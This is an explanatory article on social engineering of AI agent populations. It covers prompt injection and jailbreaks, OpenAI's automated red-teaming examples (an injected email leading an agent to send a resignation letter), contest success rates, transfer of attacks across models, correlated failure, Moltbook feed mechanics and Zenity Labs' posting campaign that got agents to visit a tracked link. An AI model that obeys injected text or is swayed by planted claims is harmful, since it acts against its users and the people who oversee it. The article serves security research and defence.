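# Social engineering of AI agent populations: how one persuasive message can reach thousands of agents

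## What do AI agents read, and who can write to it?

Social engineering of AI agent populations means changing what many AI agents believe or do by writing text that they will read. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can read inputs, use tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, and act with little supervision. The subject is newer than the study of attacks on single chatbots because it depends on agents that run all day and on places online where large numbers of them read the same material, both of which are recent. A planned effort to sway many agents this way is called an influence campaign.

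"Believe" is shorthand here for what an agent writes and does, which is mostly what researchers go by. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on ideas that pass from agent to agent. They counted an agent as converted only if its final notes clearly argued for the idea.

### One session of an always-on agent

OpenClaw is one example of such an agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as free, open-source software in November 2025 under the name Warelay, and renamed it OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars, which are roughly like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and sends text to an outside language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal, and can give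 it access to email, calendars and other accounts.

Suppose a freelance designer asks her agent to summarise her unread email and arrange a call with a new client. The agent's model retains nothing between runs, so everything it needs must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. The agent's software fills that window piece by piece.

The system prompt comes first, as standing text that sets out the model's role, tools and rules. Part of it comes from instruction files that the software loads at every session; in OpenClaw, one is named SOUL.md. The software can then add notes from persistent memory, which is text the agent keeps between sessions. One note might record that the designer dislikes morning calls. Her request follows. The model outputs a command to read her mailbox, and the software fetches the emails and adds them below her request. The model then processes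 the whole window again, outputs a command to read the calendar, perhaps opens the client's website, and continues until it has written the summary and proposed a time. Before the session ends, it may save a new note, which will be available the next day.

An agent can also start a session without its owner. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to check for new content, so it can read and act while its owner is asleep.

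The designer writes few of these texts. The table shows where each one comes from and who else can affect it.

| Text in the context window | Usual writer | Who else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer of the agent software | Few outsiders |
| Instruction files | The user | The agent, if it has permission to edit them |
| Persistent memory | The agent | Anyone whose text the agent copied or summarised in its notes |
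| Request | The user | Anyone whose text the user pastes in |
| Skills (folders of instructions for particular tasks) | The user or outside developers | Anyone who can publish a skill that the user installs |
| Emails, calendar invitations, shared documents | Colleagues and clients | Anyone with the address or with editing rights |
| Web pages, forums, social media posts | The public | Anyone |
| Messages from other agents | Those agents | Anyone who has influenced them |

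Outsiders can write to the sources in the lower rows of the table. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists much the same sources for the agent in the Atlas browser (emails, invitations, documents, forums and web pages) and describes the area an attacker could write to as effectively unbounded. Skills are a less obvious opening. Cisco's AI security team tested a skill that an outside developer had written for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge.

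All of this matters more because a language model can't reliably keep text from these sources separate. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the user's request and the attacker's text are the same kind of tokens, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt and the user priority over a web page, but that priority is a learned tendency that unusual wording can defeat.

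The same slides compare the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equivalent defense for language models, which receive instructions and data in the same stream of ordinary language. George Chalhoub of University College London told *Fortune* that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (Beatrice Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

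### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

That attack is prompt injection: someone places instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its own rules, usually within one conversation. The attacker is typically the user, who wants something the developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, the user is the victim, and the action may be one the agent performs every day, such as sending an email. OpenAI tests for the two separately and lists them under separate headings in its October 7, 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*.

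OpenAI trained a model to look for attacks on its own browser agent. In one demonstration, this automated attacker put an email with hidden instructions into a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. After OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks, the updated version noticed the email and asked the user what to do.

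Researchers have found such weaknesses in products that companies already use. The UT Austin slides cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

### Can developers solve prompt injection?

In the December 22, 2025 post that described the resignation letter, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering on the web. The company said that the nature of the problem makes it difficult to offer guarantees that hold every time, and that it expected to work on the problem for years. But it was optimistic about making attacks rarer and more expensive. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was less hopeful. He told Nolan that automated testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic.

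Attacks have succeeded less often since then, at least in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained to attack other models while those models trained to resist. In an internal copy of a published prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose Sol version failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

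That last figure comes from testing Sol against GPT-Red, the same attacker OpenAI trained it against, so an attacker with different habits might do better. It also covers only direct attacks, which arrive through the chat itself, whereas the emails and web pages in the table above reach an agent indirectly. Indirect attacks succeed more often. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's August averages were 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for its sister models Terra and Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate, but the two tests used different attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The indirect rate is the relevant one for studying agent populations, because text in a shared feed or file always reaches agents indirectly.

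OpenAI's position has changed much less than its reported figures. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which OpenAI published in March, assumes that some attacks will succeed and recommends building systems in which a deceived agent can do little damage. In the July post, OpenAI reported that further training had turned up new threats that could break existing models. It also described a trial on a live agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't claim in either post that the problem is solved. Security specialists outside the company hold a similar view. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt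 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

### Three ways text can change an agent

Tests like OpenAI's count an attack as successful when the agent does what the attacker wanted. The results reveal little about how the text achieved this, which matters a good deal for understanding how attacks spread. In earlier work, Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish several mechanisms, three of which cover most cases.

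Researchers have built adversarial strings, sequences of characters that exploit the way a model processes input and force it to reproduce them as soon as they enter its context window. These strings work without an argument and may make no sense to a human reader. They spread well, but they have a drawback for an attacker because, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues, they leave the agent able to do little except repeat the string.

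Other text spreads because the surrounding software copies it. Many agent systems store incoming text and images unchanged in a shared database, search it when a new task comes in, and paste the closest matches into the agent's context window. The software can therefore copy a malicious passage from the database into one agent's context after another, even if no agent finds it convincing.

The third way is persuasion, in which the agent adopts an idea or a goal because of what the text says and passes it on in its own messages. The persuasion may use reasons, as when agents in the *Mind Viruses* experiments exchanged arguments about the moral status of AI. It may appeal to identity, and a common technique in those experiments was to cast the agent as the guardian of an important cultural memory. Social pressure also works, through repeated messages from agents that have already adopted the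 idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect persuasion to become more important as agent populations grow and developers close off the two easier ways.

Real messages often combine these mechanisms. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* persuaded agents, but they also came with instructions to write the idea into memory files. The software then reloaded those files, so the ideas no longer depended on persuasion alone. A further mechanism, which researchers call subliminal learning, fits none of the three. One agent can shift another's dispositions through text that appears unrelated to them, and neither agent shows any sign of noticing.

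### How far the comparison with deceiving people holds

In computer security, social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving the people who run it, for instance with an email that appears to come from their boss. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

Attackers have shifted from plain commands to plausible stories. According to OpenAI, an early attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include commands for visiting AI systems, and models would often obey. Newer models mostly ignore such commands. One attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 was written as a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, with a few ordinary tasks and an assurance that the assistant had permission to handle employee data. It worked in half of the trials with one particular user request. A filter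 that scans for suspicious commands would find little to flag in such a message, because it would have to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so a sensible employer caps refunds as well as training staff.

The technology site The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. It argued that people can learn to resist scams, which exploit inattention, trust and haste, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models that the developer is responsible for fixing. In the site's view, equating the two makes the flaw look normal and shifts some of the responsibility onto users.

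This objection fits a bare command well, since an office worker would not resign just because an email said to. It fits persuasion less well, because an agent that adopts a cause after several rounds of argument has done more than mistake data for an order. Models, like people, can also be trained to resist manipulation. OpenAI trains its models on successful attacks, and their failure rates fall. It expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human worker, but adds that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

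Another weakness of the analogy is that agents have fewer ways to check a message. An employee who doubts an email can ask the supposed sender in person, but an agent can usually check only by reading more text, some of which the same attacker may have written.

### Many readers, or a chain of readers

AI agents' shared information environment consists of the feeds, files, memories, web pages and message channels that many agents read and that others can write to. A message can reach many agents through this environment by two routes, which are often confused.

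In one-to-many exposure, many agents read the same original message directly. The doctored Wikipedia article is a small example. If a thousand agents open it in a week, they all read the attacker's own words without any agent having to pass them on. The attacker's reach depends on how many agents visit the page, and new exposure through that page stops once an editor removes the passage.

The other is agent-to-agent transmission, in which an agent that has taken up a message passes it to another agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with six agents that shared a programming project. They planted an idea in one agent's system prompt and left that agent a single tool, which sent private messages. In one version of the experiment, it could message all five of the other agents. In another, it could message only one, and the remaining four could encounter the idea only if that agent passed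 it on. Each step from one agent to the next is a hop. The idea spread much less easily in the second version and often failed to get beyond the first recipient.

For one-to-many exposure, an attacker only needs text that influences the agents that read it. For transmission, the text must also get those agents to write something that influences the next readers, so a message can influence its readers without spreading further. Many real channels allow both exposure and transmission. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, a thousand agents can read one post, and any of them can repeat it in a post of its own.

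## How does influencing many agents differ from jailbreaking one?

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants one model to produce something its developer forbids, and can stop after one success. Someone who posts on Moltbook to sway its agents wants a result that depends on many of them, such as a post at the top of a ranking or a claim that most of a group repeats. No particular agent has to be persuaded, so the campaign can succeed even if nearly all of its readers ignore or reject the message.

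| | Jailbreak of one model | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One forbidden output or action | A change in what a group of agents believes or does |
| Cost | Finding a wording that works | Finding a wording, and a place where many agents will read it; each further reader costs almost nothing |
| Persistence | Usually ends with the conversation | Can last as long as the text stays in a feed, file or memory |
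| Detection | The output breaks a rule, so a filter can look for it | Each agent may behave normally; the pattern appears only across agents |
| Measure of success | Whether the model broke the rule | Number of agents exposed, number that shifted, how long the shift lasted, what the group then did |

Jailbreak researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model break a rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, averages each attack's rate over the models tested. Measuring a campaign's effect on many agents takes more work, because researchers have to know what position each agent held beforehand and which messages it read.

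*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and Salesforce, describes a simulated social network in which some agents argued for or against a policy. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the same seven-option question about the policy. They used the probability that the model assigned to each option to calculate a stance between 0 (against) and 1 (for), and they logged which agents had seen whose posts. Many agents' stances shifted without any sign of it in their messages, so a moderator who read only the posts would have missed much of the movement. Only 0.18% of their messages announced a reversal and 12.4% a softening.

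### Expected reach

A simple formula gives the expected size of a campaign:

expected number of agents that comply = N × e × p

The number of agents that comply with a message is N × e × p, where N is the population size, e is the share of agents exposed to the message, and p is the share of exposed agents that comply. For example, if 10% of 100,000 agents read a post and 2% of those do what it asks, 200 agents comply. This formula counts only agents that read the original message. If agents pass it on, the total also depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of further agents that each influenced agent influences.

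The formula gives an average, and actual results can fall far from it. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 exposed agents comply on average, an assumed rate a little below OpenAI's August averages for indirect attacks. If each agent responds independently of the others, about 200 comply. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14, so almost every such campaign would end with between 160 and 240 complying agents.

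Now suppose that all 10,000 agents run the same model, and that any given wording works on every copy or on none. If 2% of wordings work, then about 2% of campaigns persuade all 10,000 agents and the rest persuade none. The average is still 200 agents per campaign, but the standard deviation is 1,400.

Real populations fall between these extremes. For n exposed agents, the general formula is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

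where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' responses. It equals (q − p)/(1 − p), where q is the chance that a second agent complies given that the first one did. Even a weak link matters. If one agent's compliance raises the next agent's chance from 2% to just 3%, ρ is about 0.01 and the standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 140. A larger population doesn't smooth this out, as it would with independent agents.

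### What an author gains from testing

If the agents are identical, an author can test messages on their own copy, and a wording that works there will work on all the others. If 2% of wordings work, the author needs 50 tries on average to find one, and 150 tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The author then publishes only the wording that worked and influences all 10,000 agents. The search takes the same number of tries whether ten agents or a million read the result. Testing beforehand doesn't help if the agents respond independently, because a success on the test agent is luck and doesn't predict how the next agent will respond.

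Anyone can pay to use the same commercial models that OpenClaw agents use, and OpenClaw's own code is public. But the author of a persuasive message can't copy the owners' emails, notes and requests, which also affect how an agent responds.

A published success rate of 0.5% could mean that every wording works on one agent in 200, that one wording in 200 works on every agent, or something in between. The best evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public contest where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attempt hid instructions in an email, file or web page. It succeeded if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of this. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

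The team later reran a selection of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again on the same model at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, that is about 100 times its average rate in the contest. This repeat rate corresponds to a ρ of around 0.5, which is far from independence but also some way from all or none. *Phishing for Agents*, an older Columbia University study, found a result closer to all or none. Each agent it tested gave away credit card details in 10 out of 10 trials once the agent had reached the attackers' website.

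These figures probably overstate the correlation among deployed agents. The reruns repeated the same scenario, whereas real agents read a message during different tasks. Contestants also saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for one-step attacks of this kind.

Correlation can also help the defender. An untested wording usually fails on every copy, and a developer who finds one that works and trains the model against it protects all the copies at once.

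### Do attacks transfer between models?

Running many different models gives a population some protection, because a wording that breaks one model may fail on another. But attacks that break a robust model tend to work on weaker ones too. In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

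*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry among six models. Prompt injections diverted the agents in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. An attacker who tests an injection on the most resistant model can therefore expect it to work on most weaker ones.

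Some attacks need very little rewording to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one contestant, that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. They caution that contestants could reuse successful attacks on other models, which may make transfer look stronger than it is. Old attacks tend to work less well on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late for the contest, and 16% of the collected attacks worked on it, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though none of those attacks had been written for Gemini 3 Pro.

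### How alike are deployed agents?

There are few public figures on which models deployed agents run. The security firm Wiz found in Moltbook's exposed database that about 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to some 17,000 people, an average of 88 each (reported in Tran, 2026, *Lessons from Moltbook*). An owner with 88 agents has little reason to give each one a different model, so the agents are probably less varied than their number suggests, though this is a guess based only on ownership.

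Economists call many decision-makers' reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's formal analysis of the problem from 2021. If institutions all use the same model, they all make its mistakes, so consulting several of them no longer provides a second opinion. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies this to agents. One adversarial prompt can make all the agents on a shared model fail together, and their agreement makes their answer look reliable.

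Mixing models from several companies adds less variety than the number of companies suggests. Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to work cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models with people in simple games. The models' choices were much more alike than the people's when players had no reason to match or differ, and people far outperformed the models when the game rewarded choosing differently from one another.

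### How a small share can decide the result

Suppose 10,000 agents are voting between two proposals, and A would beat B by 5,050 votes to 4,950. B wins if 51 of A's supporters switch. Now suppose every agent reads a message that has a 2% chance of switching each of A's supporters. If the agents respond independently, about 101 will switch, and the message will almost always overturn the vote. If the agents are identical and all respond the same way, an untested message will overturn the vote only one time in fifty, but when it works it would overturn even a landslide. An author who has tested the wording can expect to win both close votes and landslides.

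Rankings are even easier to move. If most posts on a forum get a handful of upvotes, 200 upvotes from an audience of 10,000 can put a post at the top, where more agents will read it. In markets, traders who share a mistake move the price because they all trade in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied trading by language-model agents and found that their errors coincided when they received adversarial information. Prices then strayed five to seven times as far from their proper level as they did with random noise alone. Tran notes that early research suggests a small committed minority, once it passes a critical size, can flip a convention that a group has settled on through repeated contact.

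The harm comes from the agents' combined actions, so an attacker may ask each agent only for something harmless. An assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours, which Tran cites, flagged 506 prompt injections. It listed upvoting posts and following accounts among the things they could make an agent do. Researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to one actor. An upvote breaks no rule, and an agent that gives one looks like any other user. OpenAI's advice to limit what a deceived agent can do offers little protection, because any useful limit on a forum agent would still let it vote.

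Attackers have used the same trick outside social networks. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude break the work into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) uses the case to argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each member's conduct looks safe. The case is evidence about detection but provides little about persuasion, because the agents took orders directly from the hackers.

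### Where risk researchers place the problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the usual starting point. It sorts the ways a group of agents can fail into three types, based on the agents' incentives: miscoordination (they share a goal but fail to work together), conflict (their goals differ and they fail to cooperate) and collusion (they cooperate where they should compete). An influence campaign doesn't fit this scheme well, because the agents can go wrong without any incentive to do so. The report acknowledges in a footnote that in some risks the agents' vulnerabilities matter more than their objectives.

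The campaign fits better among the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list next, two of which together cover it. "Network effects" includes errors that propagate and similar agents that fail together, and "multi-agent security" includes cascading security failures and attacks on agents as representatives of their owners. The report also has an entry called "Social Engineering at Scale", but it is mainly about agents manipulating people.

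In later work, Anderson, who works for the same foundation, instead separates misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent from misbehaviour that many agents pick up from a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's code repository. This is close to the distinction between agent-to-agent transmission and one-to-many exposure. He thinks AI companies underestimate such correlated failures, and suggests monitoring a group of agents with models from a different family.

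*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Moltbook is closest to the third kind, where Reid and colleagues expect failures to affect whole populations of agents. According to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, an organisation in that setting can either lock down its agents and trust nobody, or let them deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards.

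Google DeepMind researchers classify harmful web content by what it targets. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, slanted or authoritative-sounding text targets an agent's reasoning, while "systemic traps" target networks of agents. A persuasive campaign aimed at many agents fits both classes. This overlap supports a comment by one of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who called multi-agent systems more a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk.

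### If every agent resisted injection

A sceptic can go further and point out that if p is zero, N × e × p is zero however many agents there are. On this view, the population problem is just the familiar problem of prompt injection multiplied by a large number, and developers should fix the individual agent. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) argues instead that groups of agents bring risks that can't be reduced to the weaknesses of a single agent.

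The sceptic has a good case when messages contain instructions. Reducing the success rate against a single agent reduces the expected reach in proportion, and developers have reduced that rate a lot. But agents resist injection by refusing instructions from unauthorized sources, which doesn't protect them from false claims, since these contain no instructions. If a user asks an agent which of two car seats is safer, and the agent reads a fabricated crash test and recommends the wrong one, it has done what its user asked. An agent that ignored everything it read would be safe from this but useless for research.

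*Belief Cascades* tested messages of this kind. The persuader posted arguments for one of 55 policy statements, with no hidden commands. In the runs with a single persuader, that role went to the agent with the most followers in a network of 18 to 42 agents. After ten rounds, between 69% and 83% of the other agents in the four sparser networks had moved toward the persuader's view by at least a tenth of the scale, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. These rates are far higher than the 2% in the worked example, but shifting an agent's stance is a much smaller effect than getting it to take a harmful action.

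This result is uncertain because the software described each agent's current stance to it in its persona, so an early shift could reinforce itself, and because extra exposure to the persuader's posts didn't predict further movement in these runs. The evidence is firmer where two persuaders argued against each other. On all four models, direct exposure to either side correlated with movement toward that side, totalling between 0.16 and 0.32 of the scale over a run. But the agents ended close to the model's stance before it read anything, so an opponent largely cancelled the effect. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) are also old, and the agents had no tools for checking claims. Policy questions have no agreed answer to look up, whereas a false statement of fact might be less persuasive to an agent that can search.

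A better model would probably, on average, judge sources better and so resist false claims as well as false orders. But copies of a model judge credibility by the same cues, so a forgery good enough to convince one is likely to convince many. Greater ability doesn't make models less alike, either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that errors were more closely correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company.

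## How does a feed put one post before thousands of agents?

On a forum, the feed largely determines the share of agents that a message reaches, which is e in the formula N × e × p. The site's software ranks the posts, and each agent downloads a few from the top of the list and never sees the rest. Moltbook, the main example that researchers have studied, opened on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it that March. It works much like Reddit, with discussion boards called submolts, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people can only read.

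### From waking to acting

An owner connects an OpenClaw agent to Moltbook by installing a skill. The skill includes instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, which runs every 30 minutes by default, according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Zenity Labs is the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents.

When the heartbeat wakes the agent, the agent downloads a short file of check-in instructions from Moltbook. Following those instructions, it requests the 15 newest posts from the submolts and accounts it follows. It can also request the 15 newest posts on the whole site and the top 10 in a ranking called "Hot". Moltbook's server sends back the lists, which enter the agent's context window. The agent may then vote, comment, write a post, open a link or do nothing. If the owner has given the agent access to email and files, it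 can use them in the same session.

Agents with different owners receive much the same posts. A new account follows the largest submolts by default, including "general", which was so busy that Zenity Labs found the personal and site-wide lists of posts nearly identical. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, analysed 44,411 posts from before February 1 and also found that "general" had the most posts, comments and votes among the ten submolts with the most subscribers. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents happened through new posts, rather than through mentions, private messages or trending posts.

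The check-in file reaches agents without any ranking. Agents download it again at each heartbeat, so anyone who controlled it could give new instructions to every agent on the default schedule within half an hour. Normally only Moltbook's operator controls the file, so an owner who installs the skill is trusting the company as well as the other agents.

### How long a post stays in view

A post that drops off the list between two of an agent's checks never reaches that agent. If agents check every T minutes, at evenly spread times, and a post stays on the list for v minutes, the share of agents it reaches is

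e = v / T

as long as v is no longer than T. Zenity Labs found that a post usually stayed on the list of new posts for five to ten minutes. With a check every 30 minutes, five minutes is enough to reach 17% of agents and ten minutes 33%. When spam was heaviest, a post dropped out of the newest 15 in less than a minute, so it reached about 3% at most.

Many agents probably check less often than that. Moltbook's check-in file suggests looking at the feed "every few hours", and Li gives the usual interval as four hours or more. If agents check every four hours, a post visible for ten minutes reaches 4% of them, and one visible for a minute reaches 0.4%.

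How long a post stays in view depends on how fast other posts arrive. If the list holds 15 posts and the site receives r posts a minute, each post stays on the list for 15/r minutes. The table applies this formula to three periods. The total for January 31 comes from Jiang and colleagues' counts. The February 9 figure comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 148,335 agents for a month. The spring figure comes from *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026).

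| Period in 2026 | Posts per minute | Time among the 15 newest | Share reached if agents check every 30 minutes | Share reached if agents check every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 25 | 36 seconds | 2% | 0.2% |
| February 9 | 258 | 3.5 seconds | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| April 19 to May 3 | 9.4 | 96 seconds | 5% | 0.7% |

These are averages for the site-wide list, but posts arrive in bursts. They are well below the five to ten minutes Zenity Labs observed, perhaps because it posted at quieter times or some agents request longer lists.

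An author whose posts are visible only briefly can reach more agents by posting repeatedly. If each of k posts independently reaches a share e of the agents, the share that sees at least one is 1 − (1 − e)^k. For agents that check the feed every 30 minutes, ten posts would reach 84% of them if each post is visible for five minutes, and 29% if each is visible for one minute.

### Spam

The peak on February 9 came from mbc-20, a scheme for trading tokens through posts that contain a line of machine-readable text. Accounts published 356,389 such posts that day, 96% of everything on the site. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) studied 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and found two spam campaigns, which peaked at around 5,000 posts in a minute. At that rate, a post leaves the list of 15 in about a fifth of a second.

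Spam from other accounts hides an attacker's post as effectively as anyone else's, but an attacker who sends the spam is likely to be seen. A spammer who writes 10% of all new posts has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in any list of 15 posts, since 1 − 0.9^15 is 0.79. By comparison, an ordinary author with one post reached about 2% of agents on January 31. The spammer doesn't need votes or lucky timing, but the platform must allow very frequent posting.

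Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the token scheme in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, and in about a third of them agents complained about the flood. By the time of Zenity Labs' study, Moltbook was fighting spam by suspending accounts that repeated a post. It also limited new accounts to one post every two hours on their first day and one every 30 minutes after that. Li describes four accounts that produced 32% of all comments, with less than a second between their actions. After Moltbook intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%.

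### Votes and the "Hot" list

Votes are supposed to lift good posts out of this stream. Forums like Reddit rank "hot" posts by combining votes with age, so older posts sink. Moltbook's published code describes a ranking like this, but Zenity Labs found that some posts had held top positions for more than 17 days. A new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top ten.

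A post's reach was either small or very large. A new post might reach a few percent of agents before it disappeared, while one stuck at the top reached every agent that requested the "Hot" list, at every check. An agent on the 30-minute schedule would have downloaded such a post about 800 times in 17 days. Zenity Labs thinks some posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments because the same agents kept coming back and commenting again. Upvotes didn't build up this way because an agent's second upvote cancels its first.

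Most posts got no such attention. In Feng and colleagues' data, 65.6% received no comments. Li cites an earlier crawl of nearly 100,000 posts in which the Gini coefficient for upvotes was 0.979, where 0 means every post gets the same number and 1 means a single post gets them all.

It's unclear how many of the votes came from separate agents. Jiang and colleagues recorded a post with 316,857 upvotes when only 12,684 accounts had ever posted or created a submolt. Accounts that never post can still vote, but so can accounts that one person has registered in bulk. The largest submolts had over 100 upvotes for each downvote. But posts that openly asked for unsafe actions consistently attracted downvotes, so voting gave some protection against the crudest attacks.

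Votes may also affect what agents write next. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, especially if they were already popular. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its highest-scoring one. That share would exceed half even if votes had no effect, provided agents tended to get their best score early, when the site was attracting the most attention.

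For a short time, an attacker could have bypassed the ranking. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how its researchers found on January 31 that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. It contained 35,000 email addresses, agents' private messages, and 1.5 million access tokens that could be used to post as the agents they belonged to. Visitors could also change the database, which Wiz confirmed by editing an existing post. An attacker could have rewritten any post, including one at the top of the "Hot" list, and reached its audience without having to win votes.

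Moltbook blocked such edits about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else made them, but it questions all posts and votes from that period because of the flaw. Schlicht had said publicly that an AI wrote all of Moltbook's code.

### Zenity Labs' campaign

Zenity Labs then tested whether ordinary posts could get agents to act. It wanted to count the agents that were really active, locate them, and show that an outsider could direct them. It chose a harmless action, opening a link to a website it controlled. The site recorded the IP address behind each visit.

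The team began with a single handwritten post in "general". It got five upvotes and several comments, and some agents visited the website. A modified version got no upvotes or comments. The team suspected that the first post had appeared when a few active agents happened to be checking.

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of timing, Zenity Labs showed draft posts to its own agents inside saved copies of the feed. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and two of Anthropic's Claude models. They mostly ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. The team produced many variations of the drafts that did better. It published these from several accounts, mainly in "general" and sometimes in smaller submolts, and upvoted them from its own accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity Labs, and 19 comments from other accounts.

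In less than a week, the website logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses with 468, followed by Germany with 72 and the United Kingdom with 33. Zenity Labs called this "effectively a coordinated influence campaign at scale" and noted that a malicious author could have asked for something much worse.

The campaign is good evidence that posts on a live forum can get agents with many different owners to act. The number of agents is harder to establish. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so several agents in one home or office can share an address, and one agent can appear under several if its connection changes. Some visits may also have come from curious people or from programs that open links automatically. Zenity Labs treats each visit as an agent's decision to follow the link, but a log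 of addresses can't confirm that. In its conclusion, Zenity Labs refers to "hundreds" of active agents rather than a thousand.

It's also unclear what share of readers complied. 10a Labs counted about 39,500 accounts that posted during Moltbook's first 17 days. If that many agents were still active, 1,000 would be about 2.5% of them. If only hundreds were active, as Zenity Labs suggests, the campaign reached nearly all of them. The total also covers many posts, and Zenity Labs doesn't give the number of visits for each one, so we can't tell how far one message travels.

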